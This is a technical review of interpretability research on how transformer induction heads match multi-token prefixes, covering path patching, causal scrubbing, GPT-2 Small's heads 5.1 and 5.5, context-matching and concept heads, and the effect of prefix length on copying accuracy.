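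Aoyama and colleagues suggest an explanation for a similar conflict with earlier work. Longer natural texts contain more repetition and provide more tokens per update, but they also contain more distractors. In Muşat and colleagues' task, each item has exactly one match regardless of list length, so a longer list only adds distractors.

Text length and vocabulary size should matter more for longer prefixes. A text of 200 tokens drawn evenly from 10 symbols contains about 20 earlier matches for the current token, two for the last two tokens and 0.2 for the last three. With short texts or a large vocabulary, a model therefore has few examples from which to learn that longer matches help. The number of training sequences may matter too. When Yüksel and colleagues used fewer sequences, their models completed fewer stages before they began to overfit, and with 600 sequences the models gave very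 little attention to the least influential group of tokens.

The variety of chains also affects what a model learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains, which a model can memorize instead of learning to count in context. They found four phases, distinguished by whether the model memorized or generalized and whether it used statistics of single symbols (k = 0) or of pairs (k = 1). Their theory explains the sharp transition from k = 0 to k = 1 among models that generalize.

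If the training chains have different orders, the shorter prefixes remain useful after the model has learned longer ones. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) works out that the model then needs counts for several prefix lengths and an estimate of which order produced the text.

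## Longer matching in two-layer models trained on web text

Two-layer attention-only models trained on web text also have induction heads that use more than one matching token, but their circuits are messier than the constructions described so far. These models are small enough for researchers to test every route by which a token can influence a matching head. In two such models, the matching heads get information about earlier tokens from both a previous-token head and a recent-tokens head. But longer matches seem to account for only a modest part of what the matching heads do.

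### How path patching works

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues at Redwood Research (2023) measured how much of real induction heads' behaviour the textbook circuit with k = 1 can explain.

Their method follows the paths that information can take from the input to the output. A path can go through a layer or around it, along the residual stream. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, one can write a separate copy of the input for each path:

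$$\text{output} = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

If all four copies hold the same text, this is the original network. To test whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ computes, we replace $x_3$ with an unrelated text and leave the other copies unchanged. If the prediction hardly changes, that path is unimportant for texts of this kind.

A proposed circuit is then a list of important paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept the real text on those paths and fed another text into all the other paths through the induction heads. They compared the loss at each token (the negative log of the probability given to the actual next token) with the loss of the intact model:

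$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{model}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{model}}|}$$

Here $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss when the induction heads receive only the unrelated text. This loss differed from the intact model's by 0.702 per token on average. A circuit scores 100 per cent if it reproduces the model's loss at every token, and 0 per cent if it does no better than giving the induction heads only the unrelated text.

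Because of the absolute values, a circuit loses points even when it predicts better than the model. One test text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk". A patched model with weaker induction had a lower loss on "Jazz", but this difference still counts as an error because the aim is to reproduce what the induction heads do, including their mistakes.

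### The textbook circuit and three additions

The model had eight heads in each layer and no MLPs. In the paper's notation, 0.0 is the first head of the first layer. That head attends almost entirely to the previous token, while 0.6 attends to several recent tokens. The induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, are in the second layer. The researchers tested the model on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts that were not in its training data.

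In the textbook circuit, induction heads get their queries directly from the current token, their values directly from the token they attend to, and their keys only from the previous-token head. Restricting only the values in this way explained 64.1 per cent of the heads' effect on the loss. The figure was about 53 per cent when only the keys were restricted, 48.7 per cent when only the queries were, and 28.2 per cent when all three were.

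The researchers then added paths in three steps:

| Paths added | Tokens available for matching | Proportion explained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (textbook circuit) | 1 | 28.2% | |
| Same-position paths through the first layer | 1 | 48.6% | 20.4 |
| Three-token window for queries and keys | up to 3 | 55.2% | 6.6 |
| From a candidate token to its own key in head 1.5 | up to 3 | 73.5% | 18.3 |

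Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads seem to have learned to read this copy along with the original. This first step does not involve longer prefixes.

In the second step, the keys could draw on the three tokens before each candidate position, and the queries on the current token and the two before it, which allows matching with k up to 3. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. When the researchers restricted only the queries and keys and left the values intact, the longer window raised the proportion explained from 52.5 to 59.5 per cent, a similar gain.

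The third step involves what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call "parroting". Head 1.5 attends to earlier tokens that are likely to recur, such as the names "Brazil" and "UFC" in one text, whatever the current token is. This corresponds to a prefix length of k = 0. For parroting to work, the keys must contain information about the token at the candidate position, which they don't in the textbook circuit.

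The longer window therefore accounts for 6.6 of the 45.3 points gained, or about a seventh, and parroting for almost three times as much. These shares may depend on the order of the steps, since a path can matter more once others are in place. The average covers all tokens, including the many for which no earlier passage matches or one matching token is enough, so longer matching could help a lot on the remaining tokens and still add little to the average.

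The test shows that information from the wider window affects the loss, but it doesn't prove that the heads compare all three tokens. They could use the information in other ways, for instance to set how strongly they copy.

The circuit with the three-token window describes head 1.5 much better where induction is useful than where any kind of repetition would be, which fits the parroting explanation fairly well. The paper reports the circuit's errors, apparently with only that head patched, since the baseline is 0.432 instead of 0.702. Converted to percentages, the circuit explained 76 per cent of the head's effect in cases where induction is usually helpful, 46 per cent on less common tokens that had already appeared in the text, and 44 per cent on all tokens.

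Even a high score would not mean the list of paths was complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority determines the result, so a circuit with just over half the voters explains 100 per cent of it. Similarly, if several first-layer heads supply the same earlier token, a circuit can leave some of them out and still score well.

The size of the circuit found also depends on the test. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched for induction circuits automatically in a Redwood model with the same heads. Their program goes through the 305 connections between the model's parts and removes each one if doing so changes the predictions by less than a chosen threshold. With a high threshold, only the previous-token head 0.0 and the induction heads 1.5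 and 1.6 remained. But they scored only predictions of the second B in patterns of the form "A B … A B". As with the usual induction score, k = 1 is mostly enough to predict this token, so the test gives little reason to keep the paths that longer matching needs.

### Causal scrubbing of the same heads

In 2022, Redwood Research had already studied what appears to be the same model with causal scrubbing, a more general method of which path patching is a special case. The researchers again replaced the information that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with information from another text. They restricted the test to current tokens after which induction tends to be helpful. On these, the intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on the other text. The results give the percentage of this difference that each hypothesis recovered:

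| Information the induction heads could use | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Same tokens, through all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Three-token window for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Key first-layer heads left unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

In the first three columns of results, the researchers restricted one input of the induction heads and left the other two intact. In the second and third rows, the first-layer attention patterns came from the other text, so the induction heads could not benefit from any adaptation of those patterns to the real text.

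The longer window raised the total from 62 to 76 per cent, but this gain is not directly comparable with the 6.6 points from path patching because the two percentages measure different things. Causal scrubbing compared average losses, so a prediction that was too good at one token could cancel one that was too bad at another, and the test used only tokens selected for induction.

The windows also differ by one position. In causal scrubbing, the three tokens available to a key were the candidate token and the two before it, which allows matches with k = 2 but not k = 3. Parroting requires access to the candidate token, which this window includes, so some of the 14 points may have come from parroting instead of longer matching.

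Redwood researchers also tested two-layer models by replacing an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule. A rule that attended to the first token of the text and to the successors of earlier copies of the current token (k = 1) recovered about 65 per cent of the loss difference caused by removing the head. Adding successors of two-token matches (k = 2) recovered another 10 per cent. This is better evidence for matching than the window experiments, because the rule specifies how the head uses the earlier tokens. It also suggests that longer matches make a modest contribution.

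The last row of the table shows the effect of imperfections in the first layer. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend to earlier copies of the current token. The previous-token head sometimes attends further back than one token. After "a" or "an" it tends to attend two tokens back, and in "I've" with a curly apostrophe, which takes up two tokens, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I", three tokens back. Leaving these heads unaltered in the queries and keys brought the total to 91 per cent. A more specific hypothesis recovered 89 per cent. It treated heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as if they attended only to their own position, and allowed for some of the previous-token head's exceptions.

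These exceptions make prefix length harder to define for a real head. If the previous-token head skips "a", the matching head compares a word with one from two places back, though it still matches only one token. This leaves out a common word that is little help in predicting what comes next.

### A recent-tokens head in another model

On ordinary text, longer matching is hard to distinguish from recall of memorised phrases, because a model could use several recent tokens to recall a common phrase without comparing them with anything earlier in the text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* describes heads in another two-layer attention-only model that learned common sequences of three or four tokens, along with patterns such as closing brackets. Early in training, even the heads that later became induction heads helped to predict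 such simple sequences.

Random tokens avoid this problem. In the blog post *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, Eoin Farrell ran a two-layer attention-only model on them. The model came from TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, and is probably Nanda's *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*, whose name indicates that it was trained on web text and code.

Farrell began with the pattern "A X B … C X D … A X", where preferring B to D requires matching two tokens (k = 2). On average, the model gave B a probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. Swapping the two earlier passages, so that B came later, slightly increased the probability of B. The model can therefore match two tokens, at least well enough to prefer the right continuation.

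Two heads in the first layer can supply the necessary information. L0H3 (layer 0, head 3) is a previous-token head, and L0H0 is a recent-tokens head, which Farrell calls the "look-back-two" head. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell ran the model on position information alone. L0H0 then put about 59 per cent of its attention on the position two back, 28 per cent on the previous one and 10 per cent on the position three back. With real tokens, its attention is spread more smoothly, giving something like a weighted average of the last five tokens.

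The matching head is L1H6. According to Farrell, its query combines the current token with the outputs of L0H3 and L0H0 at the final position, and its keys contain the corresponding information about the tokens before each candidate.

### How far back the model can tell two passages apart

Farrell tested the limits of this circuit by putting more shared tokens between the distinguishing token and the continuation. With two shared tokens X and Y, for example, the text is "A X Y B C X Y D A X Y". B follows a full match with k = 3, while D follows a partial match in which the last two tokens agree and the first differs. The model can prefer B only if the A in the final "A X Y" affects the comparison.

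The post gives the length of each repeated sequence, counting A, the shared tokens and B. A sequence of length 5 therefore has three shared tokens, with A three places back from the current token, and requires k = 4. The post's example for length 5 has four shared tokens, which would be length 6 by this count. The count seems correct, since the results for length 3 match those for "A X B", which has one shared token.

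The logit difference in the table is B's score minus D's score before the softmax, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to D's. Farrell averaged each row over 1,000 random sequences.

| Sequence length | Places from current token back to A | k needed | Probability of B | Probability of D | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
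| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

A difference of 2.65 means that B is typically about 14 times as probable as D, while a difference of 0.32 means it is about 1.4 times as probable. The model makes the right continuation clearly more probable up to k = 3 and slightly more probable at k = 4, but no more probable at k = 5.

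The model still copies, as the combined probability of B and D rises from 0.078 at length 3 to 0.096 at length 6. It still matches both earlier passages but increasingly fails to distinguish between them.

How far back L0H0 attends explains the decline fairly well. For A to affect the match, L0H0 must attend to it from both the final position (the query) and the position of B (the key). At length 4, A is two places back from the final position and three back from B, and L0H0 attends to both distances. At length 5, the distances are three and four. At length 6, they are four and five, and L0H0 attends only weakly that far back. Farrell expects larger models with heads that attend further back to handle longer sequences.

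The matching head also slightly favours recent text, which favours D over B because D comes later. In *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, Farrell measured this bias with two one-token matches. The later continuation had a clear advantage only when it was within about three places of the end. Otherwise, the two were roughly equally probable. In the length tests, D is that close to the end only for lengths 2 to 4. Recency therefore made the shorter tests harder and cannot explain why the model failed on the longer ones. A weak remaining bias could, however, account for the slightly negative value at length 6.

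This bias may be a side effect of averaging. Most first-layer heads spread some of their attention over the whole text so far, and an average of 50 unrelated vectors is shorter than an average of two. Farrell found the same trend after removing all position information, and also after switching off seven of the eight first-layer heads.

### Which heads supply the earlier tokens

Farrell then used activation patching to see which heads the model relies on. For each length, a clean text ended with A and the shared tokens, so B should come next. A corrupted text was identical except that C replaced the final A, so D should come next. Farrell replaced one head's activations in the corrupted run with those from the clean run and measured how far the prediction moved back towards B.

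The matching head L1H6 was important at every length from 2 to 5. At length 3, both L0H3 and L0H0 mattered. At lengths 4 and 5, L0H0 became the most important first-layer head and L0H3 mattered less. This is consistent with the two heads supplying the query. L0H3 is a previous-token head, so it can copy the distinguishing token at length 3, when that token is one place before the final position, but not at lengths 4 and 5, when it is further back.

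The test is less informative about the keys. The two texts differ only in the final passage, and a token cannot affect earlier positions, so the keys at B and D are the same in both runs. Patching therefore measures only what the first-layer heads contribute at or after the changed token. L0H0 probably supplies the keys as well, since a key at B has to contain information about a token at least two places back. Changing the A in the first passage instead could confirm this.

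### Weak sensitivity to word order

An average of recent tokens can preserve their order if each place has a suitable weight, as in the powers-of-3 constructions. Farrell suspected that L0H0 loses most of it and tested this with a longer text, written here with simpler letters:

A Q P B C P Q D A Q P B C P Q D Q A P

The current token P has occurred four times before, twice followed by B and twice by Q. The last three tokens are Q A P. Before B, the text has A Q P, the same three tokens with the first two swapped. Before the candidate Q, only P appears out of these three tokens.

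Both candidates match only at the newest of the three positions, so if the circuit had a separate, exact head for each lag, each occurrence of B should get the same attention as each occurrence of Q. Instead, the model's logit for B was 5.61 higher than its logit for Q, and L1H6 attended more to B. The circuit evidently responds to the right tokens even when they are in the wrong positions.

Farrell treats this as suggestive, not conclusive. The test compares three shared tokens in the wrong order with a single shared token, so it shows that a wrong order can still count as a match, but it does not rule out an advantage for the right order. The 5.61 is also not directly comparable with the 2.65 for length 3, because here each passage occurs twice and two tokens favour B instead of one. A more informative text would contain both "Q A P" and "A Q P", followed by different tokens, and then end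 in one of them. An order-3 induction head should strongly prefer the token that followed the same order, while a head that compares unordered averages would have almost no preference.

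## Long-prefix and short-prefix heads in larger language models

In GPT-2 Small, one induction head copies after a single matching token (k = 1), while another in the same layer does little until at least two tokens match. Larger models also have many heads that respond more strongly to longer matches, but literal matching only partly explains which passages these heads copy from.

### Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small

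GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The two induction heads are 5.1 and 5.5 (heads 1 and 5 of layer 5, counting from zero). Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, first noticed the difference between them using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "the token 'board' comes next by induction".

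The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads, joined end to end in one long vector. Each feature direction d therefore has 12 slices, one per head, and the relative length of a slice measures how much head h contributes to the feature:

$$\text{share of head } h = \frac{\|d_h\|}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \|d_j\|}$$

They then looked at the ten features in which each head had the largest share. The features of head 5.1 tended to be active where at least two tokens matched an earlier passage. Both heads had a feature that predicted a hyphen, and in the strongest example of each, four tokens matched for 5.1 and one for 5.5.

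Ten features judged by eye are weak evidence, so the researchers also ran tests that don't need an autoencoder. They generated random tokens in which a stretch of a chosen length occurred twice. This avoids the main flaw of the standard induction score, which is that almost every position has a long match. Head 5.1's induction score rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with two or more. Head 5.5 started at about 0.7 with one matching token and rose only moderately.

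Random text contains few competing matches, so head 5.1 is probably not passing over the one-token match in favour of a better one. More likely, it rests on the BOS token. If only the match and the BOS token compete, and the BOS token has the score κ, the match gets the attention

$$a = \frac{e^{\text{score}}}{e^{\text{score}} + e^{\kappa}}$$

This is more than half whenever the match scores higher than κ. Head 5.1 behaves as if κ lay between the scores for one and two matching tokens, and head 5.5 as if κ lay below both. Two heads that compare the same tokens can therefore need different prefix lengths just because their resting scores differ.

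The second test used real text. Kissane and colleagues collected passages of the form "A B C … A B", where C comes next, and replaced an A with a random token so that only B still matched. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The corrupted passages therefore still supported ordinary induction, and what head 5.1 had lost was the second matching token. In terms of the formula, its odds of attending to C fell by a factor of about 23, which corresponds to a matching weight of roughly 3.1 for the second token. (This treats the averages as if they came from a single typical passage.)

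A head can attend to a token without making the model much more likely to predict it, so the researchers also measured how much each head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token. This contribution increased sharply for head 5.1 once two tokens matched, but stayed roughly constant for head 5.5.

Finally, they sampled ordinary text and kept the cases in which a head attended substantially to a token other than BOS. In these cases, head 5.1 mostly attended to continuations of longer matches, and head 5.5 mostly attended to continuations of one-token matches. The result for 5.1 is more informative because one-token matches are much more common than longer ones, so even a head that ignored match length would mostly attend to continuations of one-token matches.

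These tests are strong evidence that head 5.1 needs a second matching token, but they don't show how it gets that token. GPT-2 Small has previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4, which could supply the token by working in series, as two such heads seem to do in the RegBench model. Kissane and colleagues did not trace this path, and they say their method doesn't explain how attention patterns are computed. They also measured induction scores in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times as large, and saw signs of both long-prefix and short-prefix heads.

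### Why a model might have both

Olsson and colleagues noticed in 2022 that language models contain many induction heads that seem to do the same job. *Copy-Paste Language Models* counts 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Differences in prefix length could explain part of this apparent redundancy.

A second head lets the model predict the continuation of a longer match with more confidence. The attention weights of a single head add up to one, so a head that gives nearly all its attention to the continuation of a one-token match can barely increase it when a second token also matches. With two heads, only head 5.5 promotes the continuation of a one-token match, while both promote the continuation of a two-token match. The combined effect resembles smoothing across k = 1 and k = 2. This is an inference from how the two heads behave, since the tests didn't compare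 predictions with and without each head.

Not every model has separate long-prefix and short-prefix heads. In the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied, both induction heads used information about longer prefixes.

Heads can also differ in which of several matches they attend to most. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and compared the induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mainly to the most recent repetition and head 6 to the first. Heads 4 and 7 divided their attention about equally among all the repetitions, and head 7 also attended to the tokens around each match.

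When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. An ordinary induction head would have kept attending to it, because each word still appeared there, followed by another word. Scrambling mostly breaks matches of two or more tokens, so this suggests that these two heads use longer prefixes.

Some induction heads may still be redundant. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a dedicated copying head had only four induction heads by the same test and copied better. The added head may have replaced several heads that did the same thing, or it may have replaced both long-prefix and short-prefix heads.

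### Heads that learn which context to match

Saanum and colleagues tested whether longer-prefix matching occurs in a wider range of models. They studied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and removed a single previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They repeated a subset of the experiments on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, with very similar results.

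The main task used eight random tokens in four different orders, with each order repeated eight times. Shuffling these 32 chunks gave a text of 256 tokens. A harder version used four tokens per chunk and also arranged the chunks in four recurring orders, for a total of 512 tokens.

All the models learned to predict both kinds of text. To find the heads responsible, the researchers identified induction heads with the standard test, then measured how often each one attended to a successor from the right kind of chunk. Some heads in later layers, which the researchers call adaptive, became good at this as the text went on. Static heads, which were in earlier layers, attended to successors from right and wrong chunks alike.

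An order-k head's attention can become more accurate over the course of a text even if the head always compares the same number of tokens, k, because it can find a match only after a chunk has appeared once. In a shuffled text, the ninth chunk has an earlier copy about nine times out of ten, whereas the second chunk usually has none. By a rough calculation, if the compared tokens all lie within the current chunk, the last two identify it about two times in three and the last three about 95 per cent of the time. A head with k fixed at 3 would therefore solve most of the easier task.

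In the harder task, a model needs more context than the current four-token chunk to predict which chunk comes next, so literal matching would need k = 5 or above. Saanum and colleagues tested heads on these transitions between chunks and still found adaptive ones. A head could match five or more tokens directly, or earlier layers could summarise each chunk so that the induction head only compares the summaries.

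There is some evidence for such summaries. The researchers trained probes on the output of each head to decide whether the current chunk had the same order as the one before it. For several heads, the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate. In the harder task, probes for the corresponding information about groups of chunks were less accurate, and the information appeared only in later layers. The researchers call the heads with high probe accuracy "context matching heads". One of them, 14-8 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, attends to a run of preceding tokens, much like the recent-tokens head in the two-layer model.

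The ablations show which heads the predictions depend on:

| Heads removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| All induction heads | The 0.5B and 1.5B models fell to chance; the 3B model did much worse but stayed above chance |
| Context matching heads with probe accuracy above 85% | Predictions became much less accurate, and induction heads attended less often to the right chunk |
| Equal numbers of randomly chosen other heads | Much smaller losses |

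Like the removal of the single previous-token head, these ablations don't establish a prefix length for any particular head.

The same paper contains examples that literal matching cannot explain. One text mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". The last two tokens, "liked San", have not appeared together before, so a longer prefix doesn't help. Yet head 19-3 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was adaptive on the random tokens, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". The static head 2-3 attended about equally to both.

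Saanum and colleagues found the same contrast across 16 such sentences, each tested with its two options in both orders. In another sentence, someone who prefers fiction to science chooses between Stephen King and Stephen Hawking. The induction head can select the right name only if earlier layers have combined the meaning of the sentence with the token "Stephen". The researchers measured attention but didn't remove the head, so the head's effect on these answers is unknown.

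### How often the longest match decides

Oskin compared heads with a literal rule on a much larger amount of ordinary text, taken from four novels. The model was Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads. The study concentrates on 16 "reader heads". Oskin chose them because copying what followed the current token at the place they attend to was especially useful for predicting the model's output. Oskin selected heads on one half of the novels and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Thirteen heads, all in layers 15 to 22, were selected both times.

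The literal rule picks the earlier occurrence of the current token where the most preceding tokens also match. After "to pay the", for instance, it would pick an earlier "pay the" over an earlier "tell the". An order-k head would do roughly the same if k could grow as long as the match.

The rule and the reader heads selected the same occurrence in 44 per cent of cases in one direction of the test and 51 per cent in the other. In about a tenth of all cases, the heads' selection led to the right token and the rule's did not. In 78 to 80 per cent of these, the occurrence the heads selected matched the query only at the current token. In one such case, Mistral-7B completed "to pay the" with "coach", and the heads copied from "to tell the coach" in the same scene, where only "the" matches.

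Those percentages can easily give too strong an impression. The heads beat the rule in only a tenth of all cases, so the ones with no further matching token are about 8 per cent of the total. One would also expect little overlap in these cases, since the rule already covers the occurrences with the longest matches. Oskin acknowledges this and did not measure how common such occurrences are among all the candidates.

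Adding the token copied by the reader heads to a simple forecaster raised its agreement with Mistral-7B's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Choosing which earlier occurrence to copy from by the text alone raised it by at most 0.96 points, whether the choice was based on the longest literal match, a match that treated words of the same class as equal, or a learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens. The reader heads therefore use something that none of these methods captures, perhaps the scene or the person under discussion. The comparison somewhat favours the heads, because their output contributes to the predictions used as the standard.

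Longer matches still matter to the same heads. All 13 that passed both selections give more attention to the token after a two-token match than after a one-token match, but the size of the difference varies widely. The table shows how many times the usual attention for its distance such a token receives:

| Head (layer, number) | 1 matching token | 2 matching tokens | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
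| 18, 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| 20, 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| 19, 17 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| 20, 20 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

A second matching token increases attention more than eightfold for the first head in the table but only about twofold for the last. Mistral-7B's heads therefore seem to have a range of sensitivities to prefix length rather than fall into two distinct types like heads 5.1 and 5.5. Across the whole model, 107 heads gave at least three times the usual attention after a one-token match, and for 101 of these, longer matches increased attention by at least 50% more.

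Oskin interprets this as the same exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found in small trained circuits. The averages over all heads fit that interpretation only if the weights are unequal, since a second matching token more than doubles the attention but a third adds only about a fifth. Competition within the softmax could also limit the third token's effect.

The study did not remove any heads, so it describes where they attend and how well that predicts the output, but does not establish that they cause it. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports a similar preference for matching wording in Llama-2-7b. The model's induction heads attended most strongly to a repeated item when the surrounding "or" phrase had the same form in both sentences.

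### Copying whole words

A model can also reproduce several tokens without matching a longer prefix, by copying a whole word at once. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) calls the heads that do this concept induction heads and the ordinary kind token induction heads. This distinction concerns how much a head copies, whereas prefix length is the number of tokens it compares.

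For example, Llama-2-7b splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head copies "ax" after "w", then has to find the passage again to copy "wing". Because "w" occurs in many other words, a longer prefix would help the head find the right passage. A concept induction head instead attends to the end of the earlier "waxwing", where the model has usually assembled the word's meaning, and carries over information about the whole word.

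To identify concept heads, Feucht and colleagues built prompts that repeated a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token name, and cut off the second copy after the name's first token. They also ran a version with an unrelated first half, so there was nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the original prompt and inserted it into the altered one, at the position just before the repeated name. If this raised the probability of the name's second token, two places ahead, the head was probably carrying the whole name. For token heads, they used only random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

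The two scores identified largely different heads in all four models tested (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b). The effect two places ahead was at most a third as large for random tokens as for names, which suggests that concept heads copy meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens. Because a long random passage recurred before every name, these scores can't show how many preceding tokens either kind of head needs.

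Removing the heads separated the two routes clearly in Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Either route can copy English words on its own. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked for verbatim copies, the Llama models began to paraphrase. Llama-3-8b, for example, turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the routes was similar in OLMo-2-7b but less clear in Pythia-6.9b when the researchers removed token heads.

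Concept heads seem to carry information that doesn't depend on the language. The researchers took the output of these heads from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian and inserted it into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

Two later papers build on this distinction. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) uses the heads' weights to extract a word's meaning and its written form separately. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) finds that removing a small set of concept-copying heads makes models much less accurate at using the right pronoun for a person.

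Concept heads therefore make successful copying weaker evidence of how long a prefix the model matched. A model that correctly repeats a four-token name may have matched a longer prefix at each token, or it may have copied the name as one unit. Random tokens largely rule out the second possibility, so the results for GPT-2 Small are easier to interpret than results from names or ordinary sentences.

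### Matching on features instead of tokens

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Its tool shows what a head does across a broad sample of text but does not measure prefix length. The tool's induction score averages attention over literal matches of one token, so heads like 5.1 and 5.5 could have different scores without the scores showing why. The paper mentions multi-token prefixes only when describing earlier research.

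A head can perform induction without any literal match. In early layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, induction heads often copy after exact repetitions, whereas heads in middle layers also respond to looser similarities. Luger and colleagues found heads that match words across languages, pairs of opposites, or the first items of two lists.

The researchers traced one such case in a poem. At the end of the word "gleam", a head attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. They broke the attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. The largest came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted a line break, as an ordinary induction head would, but it had matched similar sounds instead of a repeated token.

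Such features could also explain the choices that the longest-match rule gets wrong in Mistral-7B, although nobody has traced those heads in the same way. A single feature can summarise many earlier tokens, such as the topic of a sentence or the scene of a novel. Two passages can therefore have closely matching features even if their last few words differ, so the number of matching tokens no longer determines how strongly the head attends.

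## How prefix length affects copying accuracy

The effect of prefix length is clearest in exact copying, because each step has only one correct place to copy from. After reproducing part of a string, a model must find its place in the original and write the next token. If it finds its place by matching its last k tokens, those tokens must either occur only once in the original or be followed by the same token each time they occur.

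### When k tokens identify one place

In a random string of T symbols from an alphabet of V equally common symbols, each position has a $1/V^k$ chance of following the same k symbols as the current one. A prefix of length k therefore has about $T/V^k$ accidental matches besides the right one. For 1,000 random letters (V = 26), that is 38 matches at k = 1, 1.5 at k = 2 and 0.06 at k = 3.

Three letters are therefore nearly always enough for a single look-up, but a complete copy takes 1,000 look-ups. To get them all right, a head needs a string in which no prefix occurs twice. There are about $T^2/2$ pairs of positions, and each pair shares a prefix with probability $1/V^k$, so the expected number of repeats is

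$$\frac{T^2}{2V^k}$$

A single repeated prefix usually causes a copying error, because the head makes the same prediction after both occurrences and the letters that should follow them usually differ.

| k | Accidental matches for one prefix | Repeated pairs in the whole string | Strings with no repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 19,000 | almost none |
| 2 | 1.5 | 740 | almost none |
| 3 | 0.06 | 28 | almost none |
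| 4 | 0.002 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 96% |

A complete copy needs a prefix about twice as long as a single look-up does, since k has to exceed roughly $2\log_V T$ instead of $\log_V T$. The required k grows slowly with the length of the string, and k = 9 would copy a million letters perfectly about 91 per cent of the time. A small alphabet is a bigger problem, because copying 1,000 binary digits takes k = 24 to be about as reliable as copying 1,000 letters with k = 5. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally common tokens, k = 2 would be plenty.

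Natural text is much harder to copy by prefix matching than its vocabulary size suggests. These formulas use $1/V$ as the chance that two positions hold the same token, but a few very common tokens make the actual chance much higher. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of a text, pairs of "the" alone bring the chance to 0.0025, which is 125 times $1/V$ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Neighbouring words also depend on each other. Once "at the end" has matched, "of" will probably match too, so adding it to the prefix rules out few of the remaining places.

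Contracts, tables and computer code repeat whole lines. If a run of r tokens occurs twice with different continuations, a head needs a prefix length k of at least r + 1 to choose the correct continuation at the end of the run. The two-layer web-text model that Farrell tested could no longer distinguish two passages at k = 5, so a repeated four-token phrase could make it copy the wrong continuation.

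### Copying by look-up

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, formalized this reasoning as a theorem about transformers. Their model receives a string and a marker and must copy the string. For each token after the first k, the algorithm searches the original string for the last k tokens it has written and outputs the token that followed them. The first k tokens have no complete k-token prefix, so the algorithm finds them by their distance from the markers.

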